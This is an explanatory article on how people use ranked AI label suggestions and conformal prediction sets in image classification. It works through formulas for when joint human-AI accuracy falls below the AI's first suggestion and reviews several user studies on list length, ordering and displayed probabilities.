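# How people use ranked AI suggestions in image classification, and when joint accuracy falls below the AI's first choice

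## Ranked suggestions and how joint accuracy is scored

Image classification is the task of choosing, from a fixed set of labels, the one that fits a picture. Most classifiers, the programs that do this, are now neural networks trained on large collections of labelled pictures. Where a mistake could be serious, as with a skin lesion or a fingerprint, organisations often leave the final answer to a person. The software shows its few most probable labels in order, and the person looks at the picture and the list before deciding. Researchers call this display a ranked list, or a top-k list, where k is the number of labels on it. The top label is the AI's first suggestion.

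People can make mistakes with a ranked list by following the first suggestion when it is wrong or rejecting it when it is right. They can also do better than the AI by finding the correct label further down the list or by already knowing it. Experiments use several measures of these outcomes, and the same result can look like a success on one and a failure on another.

### From a photograph to a ranked list

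For each picture, a classifier computes one raw score per label. Raw scores can be negative and have no natural scale, so a final step, the softmax function, converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by the total, which makes them add up to 1. A lecture from Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025) gives an example with three labels, whose raw scores are 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing by their sum gives 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. Softmax keeps the labels in the same order, but it turns differences between scores into ratios between probabilities. In this example, a lead of 1.9 in raw score makes the top label nearly seven times as probable as the next.

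For a real list, take a tutorial, CMKL University's *Deep Residual Network (ResNet)*, which runs the classifier ResNet-18 on a photograph of a dog. ResNet-18 is a small network of a 2015 design that learned its 1,000 labels from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Its five most probable labels are these:

| Rank | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Samoyed | 0.885 |
| 2 | Arctic fox | 0.046 |
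| 3 | White wolf | 0.044 |
| 4 | Pomeranian | 0.006 |
| 5 | Great Pyrenees | 0.005 |

The other 995 labels share the remaining 1.5%. Samoyed is about nineteen times as probable as Arctic fox, while Arctic fox and white wolf are almost equally probable. A list of only names and ranks hides both facts, because the gap between ranks 1 and 2 looks the same as the gap between ranks 2 and 3. Showing the probabilities helps only to the extent that the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that labels given a confidence of 0.885 are correct about 88.5% of the time.

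The list may also differ from the alternatives a person would consider. Someone who can see that the animal is a pet will rule out the fox and the wolf, leaving the labels at ranks 4 and 5 as the serious rivals to Samoyed. This assumes that the printed order does not shift the person's own ranking towards it, which psychologists call anchoring.

### Accuracy alone and together

AI-alone accuracy is the share of items on which the first suggestion is correct. Coverage is the share on which the correct label appears anywhere in the displayed list. The model page for PyTorch's *ResNet* lists both, in the form of error rates: on ImageNet, ResNet-18 misses with its first label 30.24% of the time and with all five labels 10.92% of the time. Its AI-alone accuracy is therefore 69.8% and the coverage of a five-label list 89.1%. For ResNet-152, a deeper version of the same design, the figures are 78.3%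 and 94.1%. On roughly 19 photographs in 100, then, ResNet-18 puts the right label on the list but not at the top, and those are the photographs on which a person could gain something by reading on. (Designers can also fix the coverage in advance and let the length of the list vary from picture to picture, which produces what statisticians call a prediction set.)

Human-alone accuracy is the share of items that people get right without AI, and joint accuracy is the share they get right after seeing the AI's suggestions. Complementarity means that joint accuracy is higher than both human-alone and AI-alone accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), an experiment on AI confidence, uses the same definition. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) applies the term more broadly, to any case where the final decisions are better than the AI's own, regardless of how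 well the person would have done alone.

When the AI is more accurate than the person, the definition's requirement to beat the AI is harder to meet than its requirement to beat the person's unaided accuracy. The person can improve on their own accuracy by copying the AI's first suggestion every time without looking at the image, which makes joint accuracy equal to the AI's accuracy alone. To beat the AI, the person has to correct more of its errors than they introduce by changing its correct answers.

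Comparing clinicians' accuracy with and without an AI can hide the fact that the AI alone would have been more accurate. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, re-analysed seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis (the AI was simulated in five of the studies) and then gave a final answer. In four of the seven, the clinicians did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. In one of these four, medical staff reading electrocardiograms went from 59% to 66% correct with an AI that was right 70% of the time.

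Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* when they gave people the AI's top two answers on items where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose from 28.4% unaided to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions, and little came from people overruling wrong ones.

When the person alone is more accurate than the AI alone, as in two of the endoscopy studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, the human-alone score is the harder one for the pair to beat.

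### Departures and recoveries

Splitting the items by whether the first suggestion was right helps explain why a person and an AI did well or badly, which joint accuracy alone does not explain.

Let a be AI-alone accuracy. Among the items where the first suggestion is right, the person answers something else on a share d, the departure rate. Of the AI's correct answers, a(1 − d) survive. Among the items where the first suggestion is wrong, the person still answers correctly on a share r, the recovery rate, and this adds (1 − a)r. Together:

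joint accuracy = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

Subtracting a from both sides gives the gain or loss against the AI alone:

joint accuracy − a = (1 − a)r − ad

The person pulls the result below the AI's own whenever ad is larger than r(1 − a).

Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 photographs, and a person using it has d = 0.10 and r = 0.30. The person keeps 72 of the 80 correct suggestions, rejects the other 8, and corrects 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Joint accuracy is therefore 0.78, two percentage points below the AI's. It falls even though the person doesn't look careless, because there are four correct suggestions for every wrong one. A one-percentage-point increase in d therefore lowers joint accuracy four times as much as the same increase in r raises it.

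Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even recovery rate, r = ad/(1 − a). In the example it is 0.08/0.20, or 0.40. It climbs steeply as the AI improves:

| AI-alone accuracy (a) | Recovery rate needed if d = 0.10 | Highest affordable departure rate if r = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.129 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.075 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.033 |
| 0.95 | 1.90 (impossible) | 0.016 |

With an AI-alone accuracy of a = 0.95, a person who departs from one correct suggestion in ten (d = 0.10) loses 9.5 correct answers per 100 photographs. The AI makes only 5 errors per 100, so even a person who corrected all of them would finish at 90.5%. At this d, joint accuracy must fall below the AI's own whenever a is above about 0.91.

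Schoeffer and colleagues prove a related limit that requires only the overall rate at which people follow the AI. If people follow less than a fraction 2a − 1 of its suggestions, joint accuracy must fall below the AI's accuracy, a. At best, people depart from the AI on all its errors, which make up 1 − a of the items, and correct every one. Each further departure replaces a correct suggestion with a wrong answer, and once these new errors outnumber the corrected ones, joint accuracy is below a. To match an AI with 70% accuracy, people must therefore follow at least 40% of its suggestions. The minimum is 80% for an AI with 90% accuracy and 90% for one with 95% accuracy.

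Their proof concerns yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting a wrong answer automatically means giving the right one. With many labels the floor still holds, but it is generous, because the person must both reject the wrong label and name the correct one. Someone who rejects "Arctic fox" for a photograph of a Samoyed but writes "Pomeranian" is still wrong. Having many labels also creates a possibility that yes-or-no tasks lack. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that the final answer can be a class that neither the person nor the AI had first proposed.

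Keeping d and r separate matters because people who follow the AI equally often can differ in accuracy. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI makes ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person follows seven. Depending on which seven, the person ends up with 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends the same separation after three studies of different ways of presenting AI advice. In one task, people shown explanations from a language model often agreed with correct predictions but recovered least often from wrong ones, though the differences in recovery between formats were not statistically significant.

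Campagner and colleagues arrive at the same accounting by another route. Their general theorem contains the condition (1 − a)r > ad in different notation, alongside a matching condition for human-alone accuracy. They also publish the counts behind each clinical study, from which d and r follow directly. Four of the seven:

| Study | AI alone | d | r | Break-even r | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
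| Capsule endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Knee MRI | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The inflammatory-lesion and ulcerative-colitis studies are close to the worked example. In each, clinicians rejected 360 correct AI answers. They corrected 339 wrong ones in the inflammatory-lesion study, so their final accuracy was just below the AI's. In the colitis study they corrected 546, and their accuracy was well above the AI's.

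In the knee MRI study, radiologists corrected two thirds of the AI's errors, the best recovery rate in the table. Joint accuracy was still three points below the AI's, because the radiologists gave a wrong answer in one of every five cases the AI got right. In 238 of those 249 cases, the radiologist had misread the scan at first and kept that reading after seeing the correct diagnosis. Campagner and colleagues attribute failures of this type to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI gradually makes people less willing to correct it. The MRI counts fit that explanation poorly, because these radiologists corrected most of the AI's errors and lost accuracy mainly by keeping their own misreadings.

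In all four studies, clinicians committed to an answer before seeing a single AI answer, so the results illustrate the arithmetic but provide little evidence about how people treat a list. The two studies with 360 lost answers show that a and the departure rate do not together determine the outcome. At a fixed a, the result can also depend on how well the AI's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* compared AIs that were all correct 66% of the time but differed in this respect, and found larger joint gains with the AIs whose confidence was more informative.

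A ranked list limits recovery because a person who chooses only from the list cannot correct an error when the right label is missing. If c is the coverage, then r can be at most (c − a)/(1 − a). For ResNet-18 with five labels, this limit is 0.64, so more than a third of its errors cannot be corrected from the list. In the worked example with a = 0.80, a list with 95% coverage would cap r at 0.75, and one with 88% coverage would cap it at 0.40, the break-even value. With 88% coverage, a person who departed from one correct suggestion in ten would have to find the right label every time it was listed to match the AI's accuracy. Longer lists raise the cap, but they also show people more wrong labels when the first suggestion is right, and the formula does not include any effect this has on d.

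### Different errors, and how much they are worth

The case for pairing a person with a classifier depends on their making different mistakes. If people failed on the same pictures as the AI, recovery would be close to zero, and no list design could raise it.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories such as cat, truck and frog. They took three sets of labels from crowd workers, who were right on 82% to 83% of the pictures, and trained thirteen kinds of classifier on imperfect human labels like these. Every classifier was more accurate than every set of human labels, with accuracies between 84.5% and 90.0%. The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes, even when they were trained on different people's labels or had different network designs,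 while human mistakes followed another pattern. Classifiers were less accurate on pictures where they were less confident, but human accuracy barely changed, so people were more accurate than the classifiers on the pictures where the classifiers were least confident. Pictures that people found hard were also hard for the classifiers.

The researchers then calculated how accurate one human guess and one machine guess would be together if somebody could always choose correctly between them. The human guess was right on 81.88% of pictures and the machine guess on 84.96%, and at least one of the two was right on 95.82%. When the same machine was paired with a second machine that was 89.95% accurate, at least one was right on only 92.34%. The human guess helped more, despite being less accurate, because its errors overlapped less with the first machine's. Replacing the single human guess with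 a majority vote of three people, which was right on 90.97% of pictures, raised the joint figure to 97.13%.

Human and machine were both wrong on 4.2% of pictures, compared with about 2.7% if their errors had been independent. The two machines were both wrong on 7.7%, compared with 1.5% under independence. Human errors therefore overlapped less with machine errors than the two machines' errors did with each other. Part of this difference may come from inattention rather than perception. Crowd workers label quickly and for small sums, so some of their errors are presumably slips of attention, which occur more or less at random and make human errors look less like machine errors.

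In the formula, 95.82% corresponds to d = 0 and r = 0.72. The recovery rate is realistic in the sense that the human guesses were right on 72% of the pictures the machine got wrong. But they were also wrong on 16% of the pictures the machine got right, so a person who ignored the machine would have d = 0.16 and r = 0.72, and would score 81.88%, their unaided accuracy. Raising that score to 95.82% requires giving up every wrong departure from the machine's guess while keeping every correct one, which only someone with the answer key can do. Liu and colleagues therefore call 95.82% an upper bound. They also tried replacing the machine's guess with the human one wherever the machine's confidence was low, which needs no answer key. This improved accuracy, but by much less.

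The crowd workers in the CIFAR-10 data never saw the AI's answer. People who see a wrong suggestion may not make the guess they would have made without it, which is another reason to doubt that they will come near the ceiling. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports this problem on 3,957 items from tasks relevant to AI safety. An ideal choice between the AI and a committee of unaided people would have been right on 78.0% of items, compared with 65.3% for the AI alone. But people who received AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors, and none of the methods tested brought a consistent gain across tasks. Xu and colleagues found less room for improvement. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items, and combining the two raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

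The CIFAR-10 models also made unusually many errors for people to correct, because they were trained on faulty labels. Liu and colleagues note that the best classifiers trained on clean labels are almost never wrong on that set. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on the harder ImageNet photographs. The best, EVA-02 (2023), was right on 90% of images overall and on 96% of those with a single undisputed label. A person who rejects one in ten of that model's correct suggestions would have to correct about nine in ten of its errors to match its accuracy at 90%, and could not match it at 96% even by correcting every error.

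## One suggestion or five, ranked or alphabetical

In one experiment, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2020) varied both the number of AI-suggested labels displayed and their order (*Communicating Uncertain Information from Deep Learning Models in Human Machine Teams*).

### Six displays for the same photographs

The team recruited 286 paid participants through the website Prolific and showed each of them 24 ImageNet photographs. The suggestions came from AlexNet, a classifier that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2012. They had released 88 sample images with the network's five most probable labels for each. Subramanian and colleagues picked 24 of these in which the labelled object was clearly the focus, making sure that the AI was right on some and wrong on others.

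People typed their answer to "What is this a picture of?" into an empty text box, so they could use a suggestion or ignore it. After each photograph they rated their confidence on a six-point scale from 0 to 100%, and at the end they rated how difficult the whole task was. The study randomly assigned each person to one of six groups of 45 to 49 people. For each label, two groups also saw a bar whose length showed the AI's confidence in that label.

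| Suggestions shown | Exact-match accuracy | Confidence | Difficulty score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 63% | 3.8 |
| Five, alphabetical | 47% | 67% | 4.3 |
| One | 46% | 71% | 3.3 |
| One, with confidence bar | 49% | 66% | 3.2 |
| Five, ranked | 49% | 73% | 2.7 |
| Five, ranked, with confidence bars | 50% | 73% | 2.9 |

All five kinds of AI help raised exact-match accuracy by more than 20 percentage points over the unaided group, and each gain was statistically significant. Subramanian and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of the assisted groups, including those given ranked lists (49%) and alphabetical lists (47%).

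An experiment of this size could easily miss a real effect of ranking. Working back from the reported test statistic, people within a group differed from one another by about ten percentage points (one standard deviation). The margin of error on the two-point gap is then about four points either way, so ranking could have cost two points or gained six. (The standard deviations printed beside the averages are much larger, at 27 to 40 points. They are hard to square with the test statistic unless they describe the spread between photographs and not between people.)

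To test whether the number of labels mattered, the team excluded the unaided and alphabetical groups and combined the other four into two. The 98 people who saw one label scored 47%, and the 97 who saw five ranked labels scored 50%. This difference was significant at the usual 5% level but not at the 1% level the team had chosen because it was running so many tests. Under three looser definitions of a correct answer, the gain was four points and was significant at the 1% level. The pooled test can detect a gap that the pairwise tests miss, because its groups are twice as large and it needs no correction for fifteen comparisons.

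The pooled test included only ranked five-label lists, so it does not show that five labels in any order are better than one. The alphabetical group scored about the same as the two groups that saw a single label.

A longer list also brought little benefit in a newer experiment. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues used a Wide ResNet, a more accurate classifier designed in 2016, and showed its probabilities next to the labels. People labelled 41% of ImageNet photographs correctly without the AI, 63% with its first suggestion and 64% with its first ten.

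The 2020 experiment cannot show whether people beat the AI, because there is no figure for a, the AI-alone accuracy, to compare with the 50%. Subramanian and colleagues do not state how often the first suggestion was right on the 24 photographs, and neither does *Communicating uncertain information from deep learning models to users* (Subramanian, 2021), a master's thesis that reprints the experiment. AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet as a whole cannot be used instead, because the team chose the photographs partly for their mix of right and wrong suggestions. Subramanian writes in the thesis's closing chapter that people did not outperform the AI alone in either of its two experiments, but the published figures support this only for the second.

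### What counts as a correct answer

Typed answers rarely match a label word for word, so the team scored them in four ways. For a photograph labelled "nail", only "nail" is an exact match. "Metal nails" counts as a synonym. "White wall" counts as present, because the picture shows a wall, though the wall is not the labelled object. "Hardware" counts as the right category. Each looser score also includes every answer that counts under the stricter ones.

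Unaided people scored 25% on exact matches and 75% on categories. Subtracting each score from the next looser one shows what kinds of answers people gave:

| Best description of the answer | No suggestions | Five, alphabetical | Five, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact label | 25% | 47% | 49% |
| Synonym | 13% | 11% | 11% |
| Something else in the picture | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Broader category only | 27% | 10% | 10% |
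| None of these | 25% | 24% | 22% |

Two rows of the table account for most of the difference between the unaided and assisted groups. With suggestions, exact labels are about twice as common, and answers that give only a broad category fall from 27% to 10%. The share of answers that miss even the category barely changes, and no assisted group differed significantly from the unaided group in category accuracy. The suggestions seem mainly to have helped people name more precisely what they already roughly recognised. They helped much less with photographs that people could not recognise at all.

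The AI's usefulness therefore depends on what the answer is for. Someone sorting pictures into broad categories would have gained almost nothing from it, while someone who needed ImageNet's own labels would have got twice as many right. The choice of score would also affect any comparison with the AI alone, because a classifier always answers with an exact label, while exact matching penalises people for their wording as well as their mistakes.

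### Confidence without accuracy

The two ranked groups and the group that saw one label without a bar were significantly more confident than the unaided group, but the alphabetical group was not. This suggests that order matters for confidence, though the evidence is indirect because Subramanian and colleagues report no significant difference between the ranked and alphabetical groups (73% and 67%).

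Order could affect confidence without affecting accuracy. Suppose someone looks at a photograph, thinks "leopard", and then sees leopard, jaguar and cheetah on the list. An alphabetical list shows them only that leopard is a reasonable answer, while a ranked list with leopard first also shows that the AI agrees. They type the same word either way but feel surer of it with the ranked list.

Accuracy changes only if the order makes people switch between a right and a wrong answer, and those switches can cancel out. If ranking leads someone to accept a correct first suggestion on one photograph and an incorrect one on another, their score out of 24 stays the same, but their confidence may rise on both. The team did not separate the photographs by whether the AI was right, so the published averages do not show whether people kept their answers or switched in ways that cancelled out.

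Whether the extra confidence was justified again depends on the scoring. People with ranked lists were 73% confident on average, far above their exact-match accuracy of about 50% but slightly below their category accuracy of 78% to 79%.

Difficulty scores differed significantly between ranked and alphabetical lists without bars, at 2.7 and 4.3 respectively. Subramanian and colleagues take high scores to mean that the task felt harder, and conclude that several suggestions make it feel easier as long as they are ranked. But the 2020 scores may run the other way, which would mean that ranking made the task feel harder. They describe the scale as running from "extremely difficult" to "extremely easy", so a high score would normally mean easy. More confident people also gave higher scores, which is strange if high means hard. In the team's next experiment, where the top of the scale did mean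 "extremely difficult", more confident people gave lower scores.

### Adding probabilities to the ranking

The confidence bars had no significant effect on accuracy in the 2020 study. They were all one colour, had no numbers, and overlapped the text of the labels. In the follow-up, *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (2023), Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues moved the bars away from the text, coloured them from green to red, and added percentages. They obtained the percentages by measuring the bars in AlexNet's published examples.

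This time 201 people identified 19 plants and 13 animals by choosing from six labels. Five of the labels were AlexNet's. The sixth was the correct answer if AlexNet had missed it, and otherwise another wrong one, so the correct label was always available. People first chose with the six labels in random order. They then saw the same photograph and labels in the AI's order and chose again. About half of them also saw the probabilities at this stage.

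| Photographs | Random order | Ranked | Ranked, with probabilities | AI's first suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 36% | 52% | 57% | 59% |
| Plants | 27% | 46% | 53% | 58% |
| Animals | 48% | 59% | 63% | 62% |

Ranking had a large effect here, although the 2020 experiment found no detectable effect. The photographs are probably a large part of the reason. People scored only 27% on plants, where guessing among six labels gives 17%, so many had little to go on except the AI's order. In 2020, seeing the right word may have been enough for people to recognise it. The follow-up's design also favours a larger effect, because everyone got a second look at the photograph and no group saw the random order twice. But a second look alone seems unlikely to add 16 points.

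People were still less accurate overall than the AI's first suggestion. They could only fall below it by rejecting correct first suggestions, so the shortfall shows the minimum rate at which they did so. The group without probabilities must have rejected at least one in eight of the AI's correct first suggestions, and the group with probabilities at least about one in 25. The true rates were higher if people corrected any of the AI's errors, as they probably did. The first suggestion was wrong on 13 photographs, and on five of those the correct label was second. On another five it was last, in the place reserved for labels that AlexNet had not suggested.

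The group that classified animals and saw probabilities scored one point higher than the AI, but this is weak evidence of complementarity because a single photograph counts for almost eight points.

Showing the AI's probabilities raised accuracy significantly across all the photographs and on plants alone, but not on animals alone. Average confidence was 56% without the probabilities and 58% with them, which is not a significant difference. One reason is that, on animals, the probabilities raised confidence among people who said they knew little about the subject and lowered it among those who said they knew a lot. These shifts largely cancelled out in the average. Probabilities can also improve people's choices without making them more confident, because they show when the AI's suggestions are uncertain. AlexNet gave the correct label a probability above 50% on only 15 of the 32 photographs.

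Subramanian and colleagues suggest that showing probabilities may reduce overconfidence. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by five points without probabilities and by one point with them, but Subramanian's thesis reports that this difference was not significant. The measure also understates confidence, because the team recorded each answer as the bottom of its range, counting "80–99%" as 80%. The two groups can still be compared, but the small gap between confidence and accuracy does not show that people were well calibrated.

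### How much weight the first suggestion gets

*Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, an IBM study (Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2021), gives enough detail to work out how people responded to right and wrong first suggestions, although it used short customer messages to a telephone company and not photographs. In the study, 54 crowd workers sorted messages into 21 labels, either unaided or with a model's five most probable labels in ranked order and a button to see the rest. Unaided workers were right 72% of the time. With a weak model, whose first suggestion was right 44% of the time, they reached 79%, and with a stronger one, at 59%, they reached 78%. Only the gain with the weak model was significant. Workers accepted 11% of the weak model's wrong first suggestions and 26% of the stronger model's. Overall, they agreed with the first suggestion 45% of the time with the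 weak model and 64% with the stronger one. These figures imply that workers departed from about 12% of the weak model's right first suggestions and corrected about 72% of its wrong ones. With the stronger model, which made fewer errors, they departed from about 10% of the right suggestions and corrected about 60% of the wrong ones.

People may choose the first label because it is first or because it looks right to them, and agreement rates like these count both. Separating the two requires showing the same labels in different orders and counting how often people choose each position, as researchers have done with candidate lists for fingerprint examiners. The 2020 experiment compared ranked and alphabetical lists, but the published results give only accuracy, not how often people typed the AI's top label. The follow-up recorded a choice from the same six labels before and after ranking. Its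 data are public, so somebody could make the count, but the published analysis also reports only accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not estimate a weight for each rank either.

Xu and colleagues' top-two experiment offers closer evidence on the effect of order, though it used text questions instead of images. The 46 participants saw two answers from GPT-5-mini, a 2025 language model, each with a short explanation. The researchers then read the questions that most people got wrong even though one of the two suggestions was correct. On the logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions among these, the correct answer was often the second suggestion, and the researchers suggest that people may anchor on the first and discount the second. This interpretation comes from reading 20 items, not from measuring the effect of order. The first answer was also the one the model ranked as more likely,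 and its explanation may have been more convincing. The experiment had no group that saw the two answers in reverse order, so it can't show how much of the preference came from position.

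## Ten ranked labels against lists whose length follows the AI's uncertainty

A list of fixed length has the same number of labels whether the AI is almost certain or close to guessing. ResNet-18 gave "Samoyed" a fairly high probability for the dog photograph, yet the five-label display added four other animals. On a badly blurred photograph, where fifty labels might be plausible, the same display would leave out forty-five of them. A prediction set avoids this by varying in length with the AI's uncertainty. It is usually built with a procedure called conformal prediction.

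### How conformal prediction builds a list

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the standard procedure before testing it on people:

1. The designers set aside some labelled images that the classifier did not learn from, called calibration images, and choose an error rate, such as 5%.
2. They give each calibration image a score for how badly the classifier did on it. The simplest score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
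3. They sort the scores and pick a threshold. With n images and error rate α, it is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 images and an error rate of 5%, it is the 950th smallest.
4. For a new image, they compute the score that each possible label would have if it were the correct one, and keep every label whose score is below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.97, the set includes every label with a probability above 0.03. For the dog photograph, those labels are Samoyed (0.885), Arctic fox (0.046) and white wolf (0.044). A photograph whose top label had a probability of 0.98 would get a set of one label, and a photograph with twelve labels at about 0.08 each would get a set of all twelve.

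A counting argument explains the 95%. The new image's correct label also has a score, though it is unknown. Adding it to the 999 calibration scores gives 1,000. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. In 950 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set includes the correct label.

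Even with a poor classifier, the sets contain the correct label 95% of the time. They are longer, because a poor classifier gives many correct labels a low probability, which raises the threshold. The guarantee does require the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they arrived carries no information. It no longer holds if, for example, the calibration images are sharp and the new ones are blurred.

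Both of the main experiments in this section used a more elaborate score, RAPS (regularised adaptive prediction sets). For each label, the score is the total probability of all the labels ranked above it, plus a random fraction of its own probability. Labels far down the ranking also get a penalty that grows with each rank. Without this penalty, the sets could become very long, because a classifier with 1,000 labels spreads a little probability over hundreds of them.

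The 95% is an average over many images. Imagine that 80 images in every 100 are easy and their sets always contain the correct label, while the other 20 are hard and their sets contain it 75% of the time. Average coverage is 95%, but the correct label is missing for one in four hard images. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) notes that some medical papers make the common mistake of describing the 95% as if it applied to each patient. No method can guarantee 95% coverage for every individual case without making assumptions about how the data arise.

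Designers can at least check whether coverage is uneven. Zhang and colleagues measured coverage on 25,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs and found it was between 94.6% and 97.8% for every range of set sizes they reported. But when they distorted the photographs, coverage fell to 91% with one kind of blur and 72% with another.

### Three unranked labels or a prediction set

Cresswell and colleagues recruited 450 people and gave each of them one of three tasks. The image task used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects taken from awkward angles. The researchers chose 20 kinds of object, such as bucket, candle and bottle opener, and showed each photograph for 0.22 seconds to make the task harder. The other two tasks used text. People chose which of ten emotions a Reddit comment expressed, or which of 20 types of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to.

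Within each task, 50 people saw no suggestions, 50 saw the AI's three most probable labels and 50 saw a prediction set. The researchers first measured how often the top three included the correct label, known as coverage, and then set the error rate of the prediction sets to give the same coverage. Coverage should therefore not explain any difference in results between the two displays. People saw the coverage on screen, could choose any label, and saw the correct answer after each item. They did not see the AI's probabilities or its ranking of the labels.

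The table gives the differences in people's accuracy as effect sizes (Cohen's d), the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| | ObjectNet (images) | Emotions (text) | Names (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-alone accuracy | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Coverage of three labels | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
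| Coverage of prediction sets | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average labels per set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Effect of three labels against none | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Effect of sets against none | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Effect of sets against three labels | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

People were significantly more accurate with prediction sets than with three labels on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1% with the sets and 55.4% with three labels. The effect size of 1.0 against no suggestions suggests that unaided people would score roughly 50%.

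On ObjectNet, all three groups, including the one without help, scored higher than the AI's 83.3%. The group with prediction sets also scored significantly higher than the unaided group, so this is a case of complementarity, of the less common kind in which people are more accurate than the AI but still benefit from its help. On both text tasks, every group scored lower than the AI alone. People reading comments with a prediction set scored about eight points below the 67.2% they would have reached by always giving the AI's first suggestion.

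But they could not have done that, because the display did not show which label was first. The unordered three-label lists never revealed the AI's first choice, whereas a prediction set did whenever it held only one label. On ObjectNet the sets averaged 1.68 labels, so at least 32% of them held a single label, assuming none was empty. Some of the advantage of prediction sets may therefore come from showing people the AI's first choice, which a ranked list does on every image. The experiment had no group with a ranked list or a single suggestion, so it does not show that prediction sets are better than either.

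Further tests by the same researchers suggest that much of the sets' benefit came from those with a single label. People were most accurate on items where the set held one label, and sets also had their largest advantage over the other displays on these items. On the emotion task, the researchers gave another 50 people slightly longer sets, averaging 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on sets of any given size, but fewer sets had only one label.

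An experiment on ObjectNet compared CLIP ViT-L/14, the 2021 classifier used in the main experiment, with a smaller version that was right on only 61.1% of the photographs. The stronger classifier greatly improved people's accuracy with prediction sets, but much less with three labels. A more accurate AI produces more sets with only one label, while a fixed list of three still shows two wrong labels whenever it includes the correct one.

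The AI did badly on bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones, and people with its prediction sets tended to do worse on these objects than people without help. On backpacks, books and candles, where the AI did better than unaided people, people with the sets sometimes did better than both the AI alone and unaided people. The researchers had not planned this analysis and did not test it for significance, but it shows how an overall gain can hide losses on particular labels.

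A short list can save time by narrowing the search, but people also need time to read it. Prediction sets made people significantly faster only on the task with names. There, people answered faster with sets than with either alternative, and both effects were large (0.9). On ObjectNet, the group with sets was fastest on average, but none of the differences was significant. On the emotion task, the people without suggestions were fastest, but again not significantly.

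On ObjectNet, people picked a listed label 95% of the time with prediction sets, close to the stated coverage of 94%, and 97% of the time with three labels. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that sets of varying length may better communicate when to trust the AI. A simpler possible explanation is that the prediction sets averaged only 1.68 labels, so an answer someone reached without help would appear more often on the three-label list.

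### One suggestion, ten, or a set of ninety

Zhang and colleagues gave 600 people a much harder labelling problem. Each person labelled 16 photographs, choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet labels. Participants could search for a label by typing or browsing a tree of categories, and they earned an extra $0.25 for each correct answer. One group had no suggestions. The others saw the Wide ResNet's first suggestion, its first ten suggestions, or a prediction set built to have 95% coverage. The prediction set showed labels in the AI's order but without the probabilities included in the other two displays.

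Twelve of each person's photographs were distorted with heavy blur or artificial snow or frost. The researchers also divided the photographs by how difficult they were for the AI, counting a photograph as "easy" if the AI gave the correct label a probability of about 0.49 or higher, and "hard" otherwise. Finally, they split each group by whether the prediction set was relatively short or long, and chose ten photographs of each type. The table describes the AI's suggestions for these 80 photographs.

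| Type of photograph | Number each person saw | First suggestion right | Coverage of ten labels | Coverage of sets | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, easy, short sets | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.6 |
| Ordinary, easy, long sets | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19.5 |
| Ordinary, hard, short sets | 1 | 40% | 100% | 90% | 8.0 |
| Ordinary, hard, long sets | 1 | 50% | 90% | 90% | 51.5 |
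| Distorted, easy, short sets | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Distorted, easy, long sets | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28.1 |
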